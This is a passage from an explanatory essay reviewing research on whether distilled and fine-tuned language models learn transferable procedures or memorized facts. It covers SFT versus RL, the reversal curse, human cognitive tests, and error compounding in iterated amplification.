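This difference comes partly from how the training scores mistakes. The standard method gives most weight to tokens the student is already likely to produce, so facts it lacks get little weight. When Tang and Yang gave more weight to tokens the teacher was likely to produce, the share of single questions answered rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. Whether distillation passes on facts therefore depends on how the student is trained as well as on which facts the teacher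 has learned.

The students' mistakes also showed what they lacked. A student without the facts followed the right steps but wrote wrong values, such as 0135 instead of 8135. A student without the skill recalled every value correctly but worked through a tree from left to right as if it were a chain.

The results show that a student can learn a procedure that is not tied to the problems it practiced. But every tree had seven operations and the students wrote out all their steps, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with longer problems or if students answered without writing out steps.

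The distinction between facts and procedures also appears in ordinary language models. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which of five million training documents had most affected two models' responses. They compared 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 - 4) × 7. Their method, influence functions, approximates how the probability of a response would change if a document counted for slightly more in training.

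For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among them, even when it was somewhere in the five million documents. A document that influenced the response to one mathematical question tended to influence responses to others of the same type, as we would expect if the models had learned a method from it. For questions about the slope of a line, the most influential documents often contained a formula or code for calculating it.

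This is evidence against simple retrieval, but it comes from easy problems that the models already solved reliably, and the models wrote out their steps. The method also relies on many approximations and estimates effects on the probability of a text, not directly on its accuracy. Ruis and colleagues found procedures carrying over only within the same type of problem. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests the idea more directly by training models on abstract procedures before ordinary text. This early training improved later learning in several areas, including some unrelated to the procedures.

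### When the rule changes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model on a task whose rules later change. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses, as distillation does when those responses come from a teacher model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

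In one task, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through a city, giving its moves as compass directions in training and as left or right turns in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

| Task under the new rule | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
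|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the share of individual moves that were correct. RL helped in every case, though its gains in the card game were small. Its success also depended on how much SFT came first. Without SFT, RL failed in the card game because the model's responses were too disorganized to reward. After too much SFT, RL could not stop the model from relying on the old rule.

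Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the training data is at fault. If jacks count as 10 in every example, a model can ignore that part of the instructions without making mistakes. They tested this by giving a model new instructions but scoring its answers by the old ones, so a high score meant that the model was still following the old instructions.

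The table shows Lin and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B in the card game. They took the written steps from a teacher model trained on the task with RL and kept only solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | Old rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11–13 | Five cards instead of four | New instructions, scored by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 68% |
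| Answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Written steps, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% | 0% |
| Written steps, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% | 0% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% | 0% |

The student trained on answers under one rule barely adjusted its answers when the rule changed. Training on varied rules fixed this when face cards were worth 5, a value the student had seen on other cards, but not when they were worth 11 to 13, which had never appeared as values in its training. Students that wrote out their steps did much better with the new values. All of them did poorly with five cards, although RL did best there.

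It is less clear whether the first student was applying an old rule or remembering old formulas. If we ignore suits and order, there are only 1,820 possible hands of four cards, so the 10,000 training examples probably included most of them, and the test problems may have been new only in their instructions.

Lin and colleagues found the same reliance on the old rule in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Models trained on "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved no puzzles when the instructions renamed these moves, but solved at least 90% if the game still accepted the old names. In the card game, however, a second model, from the Qwen family, did not show this reliance.

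These results are good evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorize. They are weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, since the best students learned from a teacher trained with RL. Lin and colleagues also chose the version of each model with the highest average score on the tests, which probably makes all the results somewhat better than they would be on new problems.

Later work also finds that the outcome depends on training conditions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize as well as RL, given enough data from a suitable source. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on long written reasoning and found that performance in other subjects first fell, then recovered and improved, so a test early in training would have missed the improvement. The models' safety got worse as their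 reasoning improved.

A student can also imitate its training examples well without learning much that transfers. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), Li, Xi and colleagues trained students on reasoning written by one of two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. The students of DeepSeek-R1 matched their training text more closely but did worse on new reasoning problems. Removing examples whose reasoning often branched off in new directions improved the results.

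Frontier models still sometimes answer a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. When Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions that are simple for people, about 8% of the wrong answers made this mistake or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Most of the other errors came from misreading images.

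The questions came in groups of four variants that required the same skill, and models attempted each variant four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but got all 16 attempts right in only 80% to 92% of groups. Small error rates have this effect because they accumulate over many attempts, so a model with 99% accuracy per attempt would get 16 independent attempts all right only 85% of the time.

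Failing on one of the four variants was only weakly related to failing on the others, although we would expect a model that lacked the necessary procedure to fail on all four. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. Something about that question must have made it harder, even though its logic was the same as the others', so the uneven failures do not necessarily show that the models relied on particular remembered cases.

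### Facts that work in only one direction

Directional asymmetry is uncertain evidence for rules in people and even weaker evidence in language models. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that Berglund's team trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

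The names and descriptions were paired at random, so there was no procedure to learn. The models had stored individual facts and could recall them in only one direction. A directional asymmetry in a student network therefore doesn't indicate that it has compiled a rule.

The asymmetry depends on how the network learned. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, got about 80% of one set of reversed questions right, while Llama got none. A different method of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also reduced the asymmetry by training models on each text both forward and backward, while keeping names intact. Success on a reversed problem therefore doesn't prove two-way understanding either,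 because the training may have included both directions.

Distilled models show the asymmetry in arithmetic as well. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that they may solve 5 - 2 = 3 but often fail on the inverse, 3 + 2 = 5, and that distillation makes such gaps larger than in the teacher. Either one-way memories or one-way rules would explain this.

### Which human tests carry over

Response time is the most important human measure that stops being useful for distilled models. A network produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, which takes essentially the same time for 3 + 2 as for 6 + 9. A student model that answers directly therefore has no addend slope (the increase in response time with the size of the number added), regardless of how it computes the answer.

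When a model can write out its reasoning, researchers can limit how much it writes, which is like making a person answer before they have had time to count. With less reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon consistently answered 55.1% of groups of mathematical and symbolic questions, down from 97.5%. On visual questions, the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The model evidently relied on written steps for much of the symbolic work. Comparing how much different models write is less informative, since they can reach similar accuracy with very different numbers of tokens.

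Human difficulty is also a poor guide to what models find hard. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting objects much easier than the models did. Distillation may increase such differences. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared patterns in models' internal representations with human ones and found an average correlation of 0.38 for the original models and 0.21 after distillation. Ordering problems by human difficulty may therefore not work for a student network.

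Transfer tests work well on neural networks, and in one respect better than on people, because an experimenter who trains a network from scratch knows everything it was trained on. The experimenter can't know everything an adult who already knows the alphabet has practiced. With a large pretrained model, the experimenter has to invent material that can't have been in the training data, as Tang and Yang did with their random tables.

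Training also helps networks less on problems that differ more from the practiced ones. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned networks on new strings of letters, the networks quickly improved on similar strings but hardly improved on strings that differed in three places. People's performance on dot patterns similarly falls as new patterns become less like the practiced ones.

Errors are the most useful evidence. HFCU showed that a network had used a practiced combination, and a wrong value in a correct sequence of steps showed that a fact was missing. Measuring accuracy alone would have counted both as failures.

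### What happens in the next round of amplification

If a student has memorized answers without learning the procedure, iterated amplification may not reveal the problem until the next round. In that round, the coordinator splits harder questions and sends the student subquestions that nobody chose for its training. Some of these depend on earlier answers. For example, if the coordinator receives the answer 40, it must next send the subquestion of what the rule gives for 40, whether or not the student has practiced it.

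Suppose a student is right 98% of the time on familiar questions but only 60% on unfamiliar ones, each harder question requires two subquestions, and errors are independent. If all the subquestions are familiar, the combined answer is right about 96% of the time. If half are unfamiliar, average accuracy on the subquestions is 79%, and both answers are right only about 62% of the time. A new student that imitates these combined answers perfectly will also be right about 62% of the time. If the next round combines two of its answers, accuracy falls to about 39%, even if every question is now familiar.

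The random permutations in Christiano and colleagues' experiments prevented simple memorization, but questions about law or science don't. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of language models in business, argues that a student trained only on answers can match its teacher on typical inputs but fail on longer or recombined ones. The student may also reproduce the teacher's answers without learning how the teacher checks them. An amplified system might compare several subanswers before combining them, but the final answer doesn't show the student that comparison.

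Asking more copies of the student model would help only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In Kelly and colleagues' results, these errors accounted for roughly half of the shortfall from answering every question correctly every time. The rest came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, which a vote among its copies can't correct.

A more direct approach is to add the coordinator's subquestions to the student's training data. Tang and Yang's results support a similar idea, because students generally improved at multi-step problems when they trained on solutions they had started themselves, including their own mistakes. But training on the latest subquestions may only slightly widen the range of problems the student can solve, and the next round will include new subquestions.

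Trainers can look for gaps before relying on the student. They can sample the subquestions the coordinator is about to ask and have the student answer each one directly, then again in smaller parts. For example, if the student's answer for six applications differs from its answer for three applications followed by three more, at least one answer is wrong, and trainers can tell this without knowing the correct one. Agreement is weaker evidence because the student can make matching mistakes. When the answers disagree, the system can return to the slower amplified process for those questions.
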